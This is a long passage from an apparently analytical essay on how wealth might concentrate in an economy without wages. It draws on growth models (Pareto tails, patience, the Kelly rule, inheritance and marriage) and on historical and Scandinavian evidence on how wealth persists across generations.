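These shares are too low because they treat the whole distribution as a Pareto tail. For the United States today, where α is about 1.5, the same method gives a top 1% share of 22%, but the actual share is 32.5%. Comparisons between rows are more reliable. Chance, like differences in saving, becomes a dangerous source of concentration well before wages vanish.

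The formula assumes that a stable distribution exists. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (Astuti, 2022) reaches the same conclusion without that assumption. When returns are random and don't fall with wealth, and large fortunes stay risky, the Gini coefficient stays below 1 only if average labor income grows at least in proportion to average wealth. Any fixed ratio of labor income to wealth is enough, though a small one may allow a Gini very close to 1. Piketty and Gabriel Zucman had found that inequality stays limited when labor productivity grows faster than returns. Astuti attributes this to productivity growth raising pay.

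Even if the end of wages removed the fortunes that come from enormous salaries, the top of the wealth distribution would change little. According to *Optimal taxation and the Domar-Musgrave effect* (2023), models in which only pay is random do not typically produce a Pareto tail in wealth. Benhabib and Bisin describe attempts to match the American wealth distribution using pay alone. One attempt needed the top 0.04% of workers to earn a thousand times as much as the bottom 61%, far more than they actually do.

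### Deaths and new fortunes

Deaths can also stabilize the tail. Jones (2014), in *Pareto and Piketty*, derives the exponent for an economy with no labor income, in which people differ only in how long they have lived:

1/α = (*r* − *g* − τ − *c*) / (*n* + *d*)

The numerator is how much faster a living person's wealth grows than the average. It equals the return minus growth in average wealth per person, a wealth tax τ and the fraction *c* of wealth that people consume each year. The denominator is the rate at which new people arrive, which is population growth plus the death rate. The top 1% share is 100^(1/α − 1).

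Suppose relative wealth grows at 1.5% a year, the population grows at 0.5%, and people hold their wealth for 50 years on average, so *d* is 2%. Then 1/α is 0.6 and the top 1% own 16% of all wealth. If longer lives raise that average to 67 years, 1/α rises to 0.75 and the top 1% own 32%.

The model produces a stable wealth distribution without wages by assuming that all newborns share the estates of the dead equally, which amounts to a 100% inheritance tax that funds an equal grant at birth. Benhabib and Bisin explain that if children instead start with a fixed fraction of their own parents' wealth, deaths slow the growth of fortunes but don't stabilize the distribution. For it to stabilize, at least some newborns must start with wealth that doesn't depend on their parents'.

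Jones then considers an economy in which capital produces everything, which links *r* and *g* and reduces the numerator to *n*. Everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, and the average per person grows more slowly only because newborns, who outnumber the dead, start with less. With the same population figures, 1/α falls to 0.2 and the top 1% own 2.5% of wealth. If the population is constant, there is no inequality, however far *r* exceeds *g*. So a post-labor economy could be very equal, provided nobody inherited more than anyone else.

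New fortunes stabilize the tail in a similar way, for as long as founders are people rather than AI systems that somebody already owns.

### Patience

Differences in patience affect wealth more systematically than luck does. In 1928 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society of more and less patient families would divide into two classes, with the thrifty living in bliss and the rest at subsistence. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In Becker's model, households cannot borrow against future wages, and each has a rate of impatience, the lowest return at which it will hold on to its wealth. As long as the return on capital is above the most patient household's rate, that household keeps saving, and its saving pushes the return down. The return stops falling when it equals that household's rate. By then it is too low for the other households,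 so they have spent all their capital and live on wages.

Without wages, the return need not fall as capital accumulates, so patient households never have a reason to stop saving, and impatient households have no pay to live on. The impatient can still grow richer. Under a common assumption about preferences (that each 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to people at any level of wealth), a household spends a fixed percentage of its wealth each year, equal to its rate of impatience. If the return is 20% and an impatient household spends 4% of its wealth, its wealth grows 16% a year, but its share of the total shrinks toward zero because more patient households spend less and their wealth grows faster.

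Concentration is then quite slow. If a group with 1% of all wealth spends 2% of its wealth a year while everybody else spends 3% of theirs, the group needs about 460 years to own half of everything. The rate of return doesn't affect this. In the previous section's examples, by contrast, families saved fixed fractions of their income, so a higher return sped up concentration. Under both rules the patient end up owning nearly everything, but at high returns this takes decades with fixed saving rates and centuries with fixed spending rates. Nobody knows which rule people would follow at returns that no one has experienced.

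Patience also has to pass from parents to children. If each generation's spending rate were random and unrelated to its parents', with a standard deviation of one percentage point, differences in thrift would act like luck, equivalent to a volatility of 5.5% a year. Trusts that limit what heirs can spend may matter more than upbringing in keeping heirs' spending low.

Saving may also depend on wealth itself. In *The Preference for Wealth and Inequality*, people value wealth for its own sake, and more strongly as they get richer. Inequality then tends to rise whenever *r* is above *g*, and *r* is always above *g* when everyone lives on capital and consumes some of it. Ordinary households in that model still do well because the rich accumulate so much capital that wages are high, but they would lose this benefit in a post-labor economy.

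Concentration also depends on why parents leave bequests. Mankiw (2014), in *Why Inheritance Is Not a Problem*, argues that high earners save for their children because the children will probably earn less. He cites a study in which the children of parents at the 98th percentile of income can expect to reach only the 65th. Most other parents can expect their children to earn at least as much as they did, so they have less reason to leave anything. If no child will earn anything, every parent has the high earner's reason to save, and saving rates might become more equal among families who can afford to save. Mankiw defends inheritance on the grounds that the savings of the rich raise everyone else's wages, but this defense fails if labor income disappears.

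In a companion paper, Stiglitz (2015) divides the population into capitalists, who leave bequests, and workers, who save only for retirement. Families move between the groups as their returns vary, but without wages, those with little wealth could only move down.

### How much risk to take

Equally patient families can still diverge if they choose different investments. Suppose a safe asset returns 5% a year, and shares return 9% on average with a volatility of 20%. A family that keeps a fraction *f* of its wealth in shares has a typical growth rate of

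5% + *f* × 4% − *f*² × 2%

The last term is the growth lost to volatility, the same effect that left the betting families above with 75% of their wealth after a win and a loss. Wealth grows at 5% with no shares, 6.5% with half in shares, and 7% with everything in shares. If a family borrows an amount equal to its wealth to buy more shares (*f* = 2), growth falls back to 5%. Under the Kelly rule, the fraction that maximizes growth is the excess return divided by the variance.

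After a century, the typical family that followed the Kelly rule is 7.4 times as rich as one that kept everything in safe assets. The chance that the Kelly family is richer is 84% after a century and 98% after 400 years. Trammell concludes that if everybody saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and at least some people invest roughly by the Kelly rule, those people eventually own almost everything. If the rich have access to better investments, the eventual owners come only from those who were richest at the start.

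As a group, Kelly investors can take a long time to overtake families that bet more. Suppose a million families each bet twice the Kelly amount on separate companies. The typical family's wealth grows at 5%, but the group's total grows at 13% because a few families win very large amounts. In a group that large, the total keeps growing at close to 13% for about 170 years, while the total wealth of Kelly investors grows at 9%. So for the first several generations, the richest people may well be lucky gamblers, and cautious old families would fall behind them. Good AI advice would not remove these differences, since an adviser can explain the Kelly rule to a nervous client but can't make the client follow it.

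### What wears fortunes down

*Yes, r > g. So What?* (Mankiw 2015) makes the best-known argument that fortunes disperse. It accepts that the return on capital, *r*, exceeds the growth rate, *g*, but argues that a dynasty would not keep the full return. In its calculation, the family consumes about 3% of its wealth a year. If each heir has two children and marries someone without a fortune, the number of descendants doubles every 35 years, which lowers the annual growth of wealth per descendant by another 2 points. Estate taxes that take about half the fortune once a generation lower it by 2 more. Wealth per descendant therefore grows at *r* − 7%, and it rises relative to everyone else's only if *r* exceeds *g* by more than seven points. If *r* is 5% and *g* is 2%, the dynasty's relative wealth per descendant halves every 17 years.

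This is a strong argument about an economy where *g* depends on workers and technology. When everyone lives on capital, average wealth also suffers most of the seven points, since other owners consume and pay taxes too. A return of 20% would let the dynasty's wealth per descendant grow at 13%, which sounds like the endless spiral Mankiw rules out, but the average might be growing at 12% or 14%. Only a family's losses relative to the average then matter. Suppose the population is constant, smaller owners spend a little more of their wealth than the rich do, and everyone pays the same tax rate:

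| Points of wealth lost each year | Dynasty whose heirs marry people without fortunes | Dynasty whose heirs marry equals | Average owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Taxes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Division among descendants | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The first dynasty's relative wealth shrinks 1 percent a year and halves in about 70 years, while the second's grows 1 percent a year and doubles in the same time. Taxes don't affect this comparison because they lower everyone's growth rate by the same two percentage points. They would affect it if only large estates paid them, or if the government returned the revenue to everyone in equal amounts.

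### Heirs and marriages

Dividing estates equally among children does not limit concentration by itself. In a 1957 model by the statisticians Herman Wold and Peter Whittle, which Benhabib and Bisin describe, there are no earnings, wealth grows at a constant rate, and each estate is split among *k* heirs. Families differ only in when their members happen to die. The tail exponent solves

(growth rate / death rate) × α = *k*(1 − *k*^(−α))

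When all wealth grows at the same rate, a fortune still grows relative to the average between one death and the next, because the division of other estates holds the average down. This relative growth rate is (*k* − 1) times the death rate, and putting it into the formula gives α = 1, or complete concentration in the long run. Division among heirs shrinks both individual estates and the average, so the concentration comes from the random timing of deaths.

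Primogeniture, under which the eldest child inherits everything, concentrates ownership even more. Stiglitz showed in 1966 that it produces a Pareto tail. In the wage economy of the previous section, heirs' fortunes grow at *sr* while the population grows at *n*, and younger siblings start with only their wages. The tail's exponent is then *n*/(*sr*), which equals one divided by the capital share. It is 3 when capital earns a third of income, 1.25 when it earns 80%, and 1 when it earns everything. Without wages, the younger siblings and all their descendants own nothing. If the population grows at 1% a year, the fraction of people who own anything halves every 70 years.

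Marriage can equalize wealth even without wages. Suppose the population is constant, every couple has two children and divides its estate equally between them, and the children marry at random. Each new couple then inherits half the estate of each spouse's parents. A couple with ten times the average wealth can expect its children's households to have 5.5 times the average, its grandchildren's 3.25 times and its great-grandchildren's 2.1 times.

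Random marriage is strong enough to contain a fair amount of luck. With generations of *T* years and independent random returns, it produces a stable Pareto tail with

α = 1.39/(σ²*T*)

With random marriage, a volatility of 15% and generations of 30 years, α is about 2.05, which is a more equal tail than America's today. But people don't marry at random. If a quarter of heirs marry someone with exactly the same inheritance and the rest marry at random, α falls to about 1.5, roughly the current American value. If half do, it is barely above 1, and beyond 51% there is no stable distribution. Higher volatility also lowers α. Above about 21% a year, there is no stable distribution even with completely random marriage, and persistent return differences of the kind described earlier are roughly that large. Marriage patterns may therefore affect concentration in a post-labor economy as much as returns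 on capital do.

### Children and longer lives

Differences in family size act like random returns. Suppose half of all couples have one child and half have three, whatever their wealth, and heirs marry people as wealthy as themselves. The differences in inheritance per child then spread fortunes about as fast as investment returns with a volatility of 10% a year.

If family size depends on wealth, its effect is no longer random. When rich couples average 1.5 children and the population averages two, the relative wealth of a rich family whose children marry equally rich spouses grows by a third each generation, reaching 2.4 times its starting level after three. But Stiglitz notes that rich childless couples who give their estates away disperse wealth.

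Having many children doesn't increase a family's share of the world's capital, because it only divides the same wealth more ways. In a wage economy, the extra children would also earn wages. Trammell argues that families with high birthrates would come to dominate only if policy capped inequality, for example by limiting the richest person's income to some multiple of the median. An equal grant to every newborn would also favor large families, since they would collect more grants.

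Longer lives change who owns capital at any moment. If parents have children at 30 and die at 90, children inherit at 60. In a constant population, adults still waiting to inherit make up 57% of everyone over 20. If people live to 150, they inherit at 120, and the share still waiting rises to 77%. Today these adults can support themselves by working. Without wages they would depend on gifts from their parents, and Trammell expects that parents would either start handing over wealth much earlier or end up vastly richer than their children.

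If people keep having children at 30, fortunes still pass down every 30 years on average after the first long delay, so estates are divided and mixed by marriage as often as before. Having children at 40 instead would slow the mixing and lower the tail exponent under random marriage from 2.05 to 1.54. If the richest owners never died, their estates would never be divided, and only spending, gifts, bad luck and taxes could reduce them.

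## Historical records from Florence, England and Paris

Luck, marriage and division among heirs should all reduce a family's wealth advantage, and the records from Florence, England and Paris are long enough to show how fast this happened. They show how long an advantage lasted when other people could catch up by earning and saving, but not directly what would happen without wages.

### Florence, 1427 to 2011

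In 1427 the Republic of Florence, short of money after long wars with Milan, surveyed its citizens' property to tax it. The survey covers about 10,000 families and lists the surname, occupation and assets of each head of household. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) matches it with the 2011 tax records of 52,000 Florentines who have surnames from the survey. Nobody can trace that many family trees across six centuries, so the study treats people with the same surname as one family. It estimates how well off the bearers of each of about 800 surnames were in 1427 and checks whether today's bearers are better off than other people.

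In Florence, a family's earnings and wealth in 1427 still slightly predict those of its namesakes today. The elasticity of earnings is about 0.04. People whose namesakes stood at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn 5% more than people whose namesakes stood at the 10th. The same comparison for wealth gives a gap of 12%. The elasticity of wealth is lower, at 0.02 to 0.03, but the gap is larger because the families of 1427 differed far more in wealth than in earnings. The rank correlation is roughly 0.1 for both.

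A gap of 12% after 584 years is far larger than an elasticity of 0.5 between parents and children would leave. At that rate, about two millionths of the original advantage would remain after 19 generations. Leaving 0.02 to 0.03 of it requires an average elasticity of a little over 0.8 per generation. But wealth in 1427 explains only about 2% of the differences in wealth between surnames today. Of the descendants of the richest third, 37% are still in the richest third and 28% are in the poorest. The highest-earning and lowest-earning surnames in 2011 both belonged mainly to members of the shoemakers' guild.

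The link between families' economic positions in 1427 and 2011 is probably not due to chance. Barone and Mocetti reassigned surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1% of the reshuffles gave a link as strong as the real one. Missing families are a bigger problem, since more than half of the surnames from 1427 have no match in the 2011 data. If the positions of the missing families' descendants are unrelated to those of their ancestors, the elasticity of wealth falls to 0.01. The 2011 wealth figures are also estimates based on real estate income, so they provide little information about who owns companies.

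### Fathers and grandfathers in the fifteenth century

Barone and Mocetti suggest that the advantage lasted so long partly because preindustrial society was nearly immobile. They calculate that an earnings elasticity of about 0.9 per generation until the nineteenth century would fit the data. Direct evidence from Florence makes such low mobility doubtful. In *Multigenerational Transmission of Wealth*, Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2023) linked actual fathers and sons in the tax surveys of 1427, 1457 and 1480, which was possible because Florentines gave their father's name and often their grandfather's. For example, Niccolò, son of Bartolomeo, son of Sandro Bandini, appears in 1480, his father in 1457 and his grandfather in 1427.

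The rank correlation between fathers and children was 0.48 in both pairs of surveys. This is higher than the 0.3 to 0.4 that recent studies find in Sweden and the United States, but far below 1, which would mean no change in rank between generations. A child whose father was in the richest tenth had about a one-in-three chance of being in it too, compared with roughly one in ten for everyone else.

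The correlation between the wealth of grandfathers and grandchildren was about 0.44, almost as high as the 0.48 between fathers and sons. If wealth simply passed from father to son, it would have been about 0.24. Direct help from grandfathers seems unlikely to explain this, because the link also held for grandfathers already over 57 in 1427, most of whom would have died before they could know a grandchild who headed a household in 1480. Belloc and colleagues conclude that families pass on some underlying advantage, which wealth at any moment reflects only imperfectly. A father who loses his money can still pass on the advantage, so his children tend to recover.

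The estimated persistence of this underlying advantage is 0.895 per generation. Projected over 19 generations, that gives a rank correlation of about 0.07, close to what Barone and Mocetti found for 2011. But the estimate has a standard error of 0.25, so it can't rule out an advantage that fades to nothing within a few generations. These surveys also compare only real estate.

Belloc and colleagues find that the father's occupation and neighborhood explain almost none of the persistence of the advantage. Marriage into the city's leading families and access to political office are associated with it, although the study can't show that they caused it. This matters for an economy without wages because machines would make skill at a trade worthless, while connections of this kind would keep their value.

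### Rare surnames in England

England has better records of wealth from 1858 on, when a central registry began keeping the value of every estate large enough to need probate, the legal process for settling a will. Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, used these records to follow 18,869 people with rare surnames over five generations. They infer that the underlying elasticity of wealth between generations was 0.70 to 0.75 throughout.

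Clark and Cummins's draft of the paper covers 21,618 people with 634 rare surnames, such as Bazalgette, Angerstein and Leveson-Gower. No more than 40 people held each name in 1881, so most bearers of a name were probably related. Clark and Cummins grouped the names by average wealth at death between 1858 and 1887, then followed each group through later generations. They use logarithms of wealth, so the figures describe a group's typical member rather than its total fortune. In the first generation, people with the rich surnames left about 190 times as much as the average person. The next four generations left about 27, 10, 5 and 4 times as much.

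For about a fifth of the sample, the draft also links children to their own fathers. The elasticity between them was only 0.43 to 0.50. These numbers look close, but after five generations they imply very different societies:

- An elasticity of 0.75 leaves about 24% of the original advantage (0.75⁵). If one family was 100 times as rich as another, its descendants are still three times as rich.
- An elasticity of 0.4 leaves about 1% (0.4⁵), and the descendants are about 5% richer.

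### Why surname averages persist longer

Clark and Cummins explain the difference by dividing wealth into underlying status, which children largely inherit, and luck, which they don't. Suppose a father's wealth is 100 points above average on a logarithmic scale. Their estimates imply that, on average, about 60 of those points reflect status and 40 reflect luck. The child inherits 72% of the status, or 43 points, which matches the elasticity of 0.43 found in studies of fathers and children. The grandchild inherits 72% of those 43 points, or 31. The decline is slower after the first generation because luck has already dropped out.

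Averaging over a surname removes luck from the start. Some Bazalgettes die richer than their status would predict and some die poorer, and across dozens of them the differences cancel. The average therefore falls by only 28% a generation. The model also predicts how closely people's wealth should follow that of more distant ancestors, which can be checked against the individual family links:

| Elasticity with respect to the ancestor's wealth | If 0.43 simply repeats each generation | If underlying status persists at 0.72 | Observed |
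|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Grandchildren | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Great-grandchildren | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The last column is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on surname averages. But it covers only 360 great-grandchildren, from families with unusually rich or poor surnames.

### The critics' case

The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues argued in 2014 that studies of distinctive surnames mostly measure how fast ethnic or other groups converge, which can be much slower than convergence between individual families. Clark and Cummins partly agree, since they expect an elasticity of 0.7 or more for racial, religious and ethnic groups. The two sides disagree about whether that number also describes families in general.

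Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, give a more general reason to doubt it. Parents pass on many things that affect income, including education, skills, location and connections, and these fade at different rates. Distant relatives with the same surname mainly share the slowest-fading ones, so surname averages give those the most weight. Suppose wealth depends equally on location, which persists at 0.9, and on skill, which persists at 0.1. The correlation between parents' and children's wealth would be 0.5, but a surname study would produce an estimate closer to 0.9. Both numbers would be correct but incomplete descriptions of the process.

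Using Swedish tax records, Del Pizzo and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.20 between sons' earnings and their fathers' actual earnings. For the same fathers and sons, the elasticity was 0.26 when they predicted each father's earnings from his occupation alone, and 0.38 when they predicted them from his region alone.

Santavirta and Stuhler (2024) argue in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* that surname estimates depend on whether the older and younger samples contain the same families. The estimates lean toward the ordinary parent-child figure if they do, and toward zero if the samples contain different families who share the same names. Studies differ widely in how much their samples overlap, so their results aren't directly comparable. Rare names may also be unrepresentative of the population. Santavirta and Stuhler still accept that parent-child figures understate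 how long advantages last, because studies that link distant relatives directly have largely confirmed it.

The 0.75 is therefore best read as the rate at which groups of related families converge, and 0.4 to 0.5 as the typical link between one parent and one child. An individual family's prospects over a century probably fall between what the two numbers imply.

### What persistence would mean without pay

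Clark and Cummins call the underlying status "social competence" and find it in other records too, including those of Oxford and Cambridge, where the surnames of families rich in the 1860s were still overrepresented among students in 2010–2012. If competence keeps families rich by getting them good jobs, it will stop doing so when there are no jobs. If it consists of thrift, judgment about investments or knowing the right people, some of its effect would remain.

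In the English data, chance gains and losses mostly disappear by the next generation. One likely reason is that the children of a bankrupt can earn a living and save, so a competent family can recover, as the sons of American slaveholders did after the Civil War. Without wages they could not, and the wealth elasticity between individual parents and children could rise well above 0.43, even if families were no better at passing on their abilities.

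The top rate of inheritance tax in England was about 4% for people who died between 1858 and 1887, and averaged 69% for those who died between 1960 and 1993. Yet the persistence of wealth among the richer surnames was about 0.7 in both periods. This suggests that bequests were not the main thing keeping these families ahead.

The English evidence doesn't show that inheritance taxes fail. By the generation that faced the highest rates, the typical person with a historically rich surname was below the 80th percentile of wealth, so few of them would have paid those rates. Probate records also leave out gifts that parents made while alive, and the early ones leave out land, much of which was entailed so that heirs couldn't sell it. Because the evidence covers formerly rich families whose wealth was falling toward the average, it is little help in predicting how a tax would affect a fortune of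 $100 billion.

### Paris, where the rich lived off property

Most Florentines and Victorians worked. Parisian rentiers, who lived off property, are the nearest historical parallel to wealth without wages. In *Inherited vs Self-Made Wealth* (2014), Piketty and the economic historians Gilles Postel-Vinay and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal used Parisian estate records from 1872 to 1927 to study these rentiers. They defined a rentier as someone who died with less than their inheritance would have been worth had they reinvested all its returns. This means that rentiers consumed more over their lives than they earned from work. They made up about 10% of the population and owned about 70% of the wealth.

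They could keep living this way because returns were around 4% to 5% a year while the economy grew at only 1% to 2%. Someone who inherited a million francs and earned 5% on it received 50,000 a year. If average wealth was growing at 1.5%, the heir could reinvest 15,000, spend 35,000 and stay just as rich relative to the average indefinitely.

That would not work in a capital-only growth model, where growth depends on how much owners reinvest. If the average owner reinvests 60% of a 5% return, average wealth grows at 3%. If an heir reinvests only 30%, as the Parisian did, the heir's wealth grows at 1.5% and halves relative to the average in about 46 years.

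Concentration in Paris was still rising when the First World War began. In an earlier study of estates, *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy* (2006), the same three economists found that the richest 1% of Parisians owned about half of the city's wealth early in the nineteenth century and about 70% by 1913. Industrial and financial fortunes drove the increase. The very rich were also older by 1913, typically in their seventies and eighties, whereas half a century earlier they had been in their fifties. Such a rise did not require modern industry, since Barone and Mocetti cite research showing that inequality in the Florentine state grew from the late fourteenth century to the late eighteenth. Neither case shows concentration stabilizing by itself at a moderate level.

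### How the fortunes fell, 1914 to 1945

In France as a whole, the richest 1% owned more than half of all private wealth just before 1914 and about a third by around 1950. Piketty and his co-authors attribute this decline to a series of shocks rather than to economic growth. *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* describes how the shocks worked. Total private wealth fell from six or seven years of national income to between two and three.

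Inflation wiped out most of the value of long-term loans made at a fixed rate. French prices rose roughly a hundredfold between 1914 and 1950, so a government bond from before the war kept about 1% of its real value. Many Parisians also owned foreign bonds, including Russian bonds that the new Soviet government repudiated in 1918. Rent controls cut landlords' income. The top income tax rate rose from 2% in the law France passed in July 1914 to 50% in 1920, so the rich had less to rebuild their fortunes with. After 1945 the state nationalized several large companies and imposed a one-time levy on wealth.

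These shocks hit large fortunes harder than small ones, since most Parisians owned almost nothing. Whether future shocks would have the same effect depends on what the rich own. Inflation would do little harm to the owners of AI companies, because their shares are claims on real assets, and it would help those who had borrowed.

Lower concentration did not bring faster turnover, at least in England. Top wealth shares there also fell sharply after 1914, but the persistence of the richer surnames only fell from 0.71 for the generation that died between 1888 and 1917 to 0.69 for the next.

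The shocks also don't explain who became the new owners. In Piketty's figures for Europe, the 40% of people just below the richest tenth owned about 5% of wealth in 1910 and about 35% in 2010, while the poorest half owned about 5% in both years. The middle group gained mainly by buying homes and building up savings, and most of them used wages to do it. War and inflation could still destroy large fortunes in a post-labor economy, but people could no longer use wages to become owners.

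## Population registers and natural experiments on heirs

Tax surveys and probate files show how long a family's advantage lasted, but rarely why. Modern Scandinavian records are better for explaining it. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have all taxed personal wealth, so their tax offices have recorded what residents owned, and identity numbers link children to parents. Sweden also recorded who inherited what until it abolished its inheritance tax at the end of 2004. With these records, economists can follow an heir from a few years before a parent's death to a few years after.

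Almost everyone in these records had wages or a pension, so they didn't live as people would in a post-labor economy. But the records separate inherited wealth from wealth people built up themselves, which gives some idea of what wealth would be left if nobody could save out of pay.

### Parents and grandparents

In 1938 researchers surveyed every third-grade pupil in Malmö, Sweden. Adermon, Lindahl and Waldenström, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility and the Role of Inheritance*, added tax records for the pupils' parents, children and grandchildren, and compared three generations in middle age. The rank correlation of wealth was 0.30 between the pupils and their parents, and 0.39 between the pupils and their own children. The increase is statistically significant, though the tax authorities changed how they recorded wealth over that period.

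The rank correlation between grandparents' and grandchildren's wealth was 0.17. Multiplying the two parent-child correlations gives 0.12, so wealth rank persisted somewhat more than parent-child transmission alone would predict. But grandparents' wealth hardly helped to predict a grandchild's rank once Adermon and colleagues controlled for parents' wealth. They applied the reasoning that Clark and Cummins used for English surnames and estimated the persistence of underlying status at 0.48 per generation, well below the English figure of 0.7 or more.

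Danish wealth is slightly more mobile. In *Stability and persistence of intergenerational wealth formation*, Boserup, Kopczuk and Kreiner (2014) found a rank correlation of about 0.25 among more than a million pairs of parents and children. The link is much stronger at the very top. Having parents in the richest 1% raises a Dane's chance of being there by 16 to 17 percentage points, from a base of 1%, and having grandparents there raises it further. At every level of parental wealth, people with grandparents in the richest fifth rank about 9 percentiles higher than those with grandparents in the poorest fifth. Adermon and colleagues think this gap exaggerates the role of grandparents, because the Danish parents were only about 35 when the tax office recorded their wealth. At that age, a grandparent's fortune may predict the parents' eventual wealth better than what the parents own so far.

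In Denmark, wealth passes between generations more reliably than income, which has a rank correlation of only about 0.15. The opposite may be true in the United States. In *Intergenerational Mobility using Income Consumption and Wealth*, Fisher and Johnson (2023) found that wealth had a lower parent-child correlation than income or consumption. If that's right, American families pass on earning power more reliably than assets, and the end of wages would disturb the existing ranking more in America than in Denmark. There is little American evidence over longer periods. Van Langenhove (2026) lists only one previous American study that follows wealth over three generations, by Pfeffer and Killewald.

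### Bequests and earnings

Rich parents leave money to their children, but they also pay for schooling, pass on skills and know people who hire. To see how much inheritance contributes to the link between parents' and children's wealth, Adermon and colleagues looked at 386 of the Malmö pupils who had inherited from both parents. The rank correlation between their wealth and their parents' was 0.31, but it was about 0.15 among people with inheritances of similar size.

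As a second test, Adermon and colleagues subtracted each inheritance from the heir's wealth and correlated the remainder with the parents' wealth. Assuming that inheritances had grown by 3% a year after inflation, they found no significant correlation. Assuming that heirs had run them down by 3% a year, they found a correlation of 0.15 to 0.19. They conclude that bequests and gifts explain at least half of the link between parents' and children's wealth. Earnings and education explain about a quarter, since holding both constant for parents and children lowered the correlation from 0.29 to 0.21.

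The figure for bequests may be too high. People who expect a large inheritance may save less, so subtracting the inheritance from their wealth makes them look poorer than they would have been without rich parents. One of the study's own checks also casts doubt on the figure. If bequests drive the correlation, it should be higher among people who have already inherited, as it is in Denmark. In Malmö, however, it was 0.23 among pupils whose parents had both died and 0.30 among those with a parent still alive. The two groups probably differ in other ways, and Adermon and colleagues trust the recorded bequests more than this comparison.

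Wealth could also run in families because of genes, and a Norwegian adoption program made it possible to test this. Between 1965 and 1986 many Norwegian couples adopted infants from South Korea, and the agency in Korea assigned children to approved couples in the order their applications arrived. Couples could not choose their child, so any later link between the adoptee's wealth and theirs must come from upbringing or money. Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning (2021), in *Why Do Wealthy Parents Have Wealthy Children?*, followed 2,254 of these adoptees into their thirties and forties. The adoptees' wealth had a rank correlation of 0.16 with that of their adoptive parents, compared with 0.24 between other Norwegians and their biological parents.

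About two-thirds of the link between parents' and children's wealth ranks remains when they are not genetically related. The difference between adoptees and biological children is larger in dollars. An extra $10,000 of parental wealth was associated with an extra $2,250 for an adoptee and $5,750 for a biological child. The gap remained among families that had both.

Fagereng and colleagues then asked how the adoptive parents' wealth reached the children. Education, income, a degree in finance or business, and transfers from parents together explain nearly 40% of the effect, with transfers contributing most. The rest is unexplained, though some of it could be habits, because adoptees whose parents owned shares were more likely to own shares too. The study probably understates the role of inheritance, because the adoptive parents were on average in their late sixties when it ended and most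 adoptees had yet to inherit.

### What removing earnings might do

Without labor income, the persistence of wealth across generations would more likely rise than fall, even if earnings and education explain a quarter of the link between parents' and children's wealth.

A formula from Boserup and colleagues helps show why. If several separate things make parents rich, such as pay, inheritances and investment returns, and each persists in families at its own rate, the parent-child correlation is an average of those rates, weighted by how much each contributes to differences in parents' wealth. If pay and inheritances each account for half of the differences, and they persist at 0.2 and 0.4, the correlation is 0.3. Without pay, it would rise to 0.4. If pay had persisted at 0.6 instead, removing it would lower the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4. In Malmö, holding earnings and education constant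 lowered the correlation, as in the second case. In Denmark, the estimate stayed between 0.20 and 0.25 whatever Boserup and colleagues controlled for.

But these calculations remove only the differences in pay between people. Everyone in them still earns a wage and can save some of it, whoever their parents were. In Malmö, inheritances made up 40% to 50% of the pupils' wealth in later life. The pupils had built up the rest themselves, and it had little or no link to their parents. In a post-labor economy, much of the wealth they built themselves would never have existed.

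The people in these registers who come closest to living without wages are children. Adermon and colleagues had data on the pupils' grandchildren in 2006, when many of them were still at school. Few had inherited anything yet, so what they owned came mostly from gifts:

| Descendants of the Malmö pupils | Rank correlation with parents | Rank correlation with grandparents |
|---|---|---|
| Children of the pupils, in their forties | 0.39 | 0.17 |
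| Grandchildren over 18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Grandchildren aged 18 and under | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The correlation with parents roughly halves once people reach working age, presumably because they start to earn, borrow and spend on their own. Ten-year-olds' savings accounts are small, so 0.52 should not be read as a forecast.

In the same study, the rank correlation between the wealth of the pupils' parents in middle age and the wealth those parents left at death was also 0.52. If the pupils had owned only their inheritances, their wealth would therefore have had about the same correlation with their parents' wealth in middle age. Without wages, parents' wealth would presumably also change less between the ages of fifty and eighty, which would raise the correlation further.

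### Returns and saving rates

In the growth models, lasting differences in returns and saving determine whose share of wealth grows when there are no wages. Norway has the best measurements of both.

*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso, Malacrino and colleagues, 2020), the main study of returns, used twelve years of tax records to calculate what each Norwegian earned on net worth. The returns had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and a person at the 90th percentile of wealth earned about 18 points more than a person at the 10th. Returns differed even among people who held the same type of asset. People with high returns tended to earn them year after year, and their children tended to earn high returns too.

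This is far more variation than the 4 points that Benhabib and Bisin report for total wealth in Norway in 2013. Debt probably explains much of the difference. Someone with a $200,000 apartment and a $190,000 mortgage has a net worth of $10,000. If the apartment gains 3% and the mortgage costs 5%, this person loses $3,500 in a year, a return of −35%. People in this position are common in the lower half of the distribution, and they widen the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles even if no one at the top is an unusually skilled investor. Few people without wages could get such a mortgage, so this part of the gap would shrink in a post-labor economy. The smaller but persistent difference among people who own substantial assets matters more. Fagereng, Guiso, Malacrino and colleagues attribute it partly to risk and scale, and partly to financial knowledge and a talent for running businesses.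 Good AI advisers might narrow the gap in knowledge, but the differences due to scale would remain.

Fagereng, Holm, Moll and colleagues (2019), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, found that rich and poor Norwegians save about the same share of their income if capital gains don't count as income. If they do, the saving rate rises steeply with wealth, because the rich own assets that go up in price and don't sell them to pay for consumption.

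This is enough to make fortunes diverge even when people are equally thrifty in the ordinary sense. Suppose two people each own $1 million in shares that return 10% a year, and each spends half of the cash they receive. The first person's company pays out all its profits as dividends, so the owner spends 5% of the fortune each year and it grows at 5%. The second person's company pays a 2% dividend and reinvests the rest, so the owner spends 1% and the fortune grows at 9%. After 19 years the second person is twice as rich as the first. In a post-labor economy nearly all income would be a return on capital, and much of it could come as rising share values instead of cash, particularly if AI companies reinvest most of their profits.

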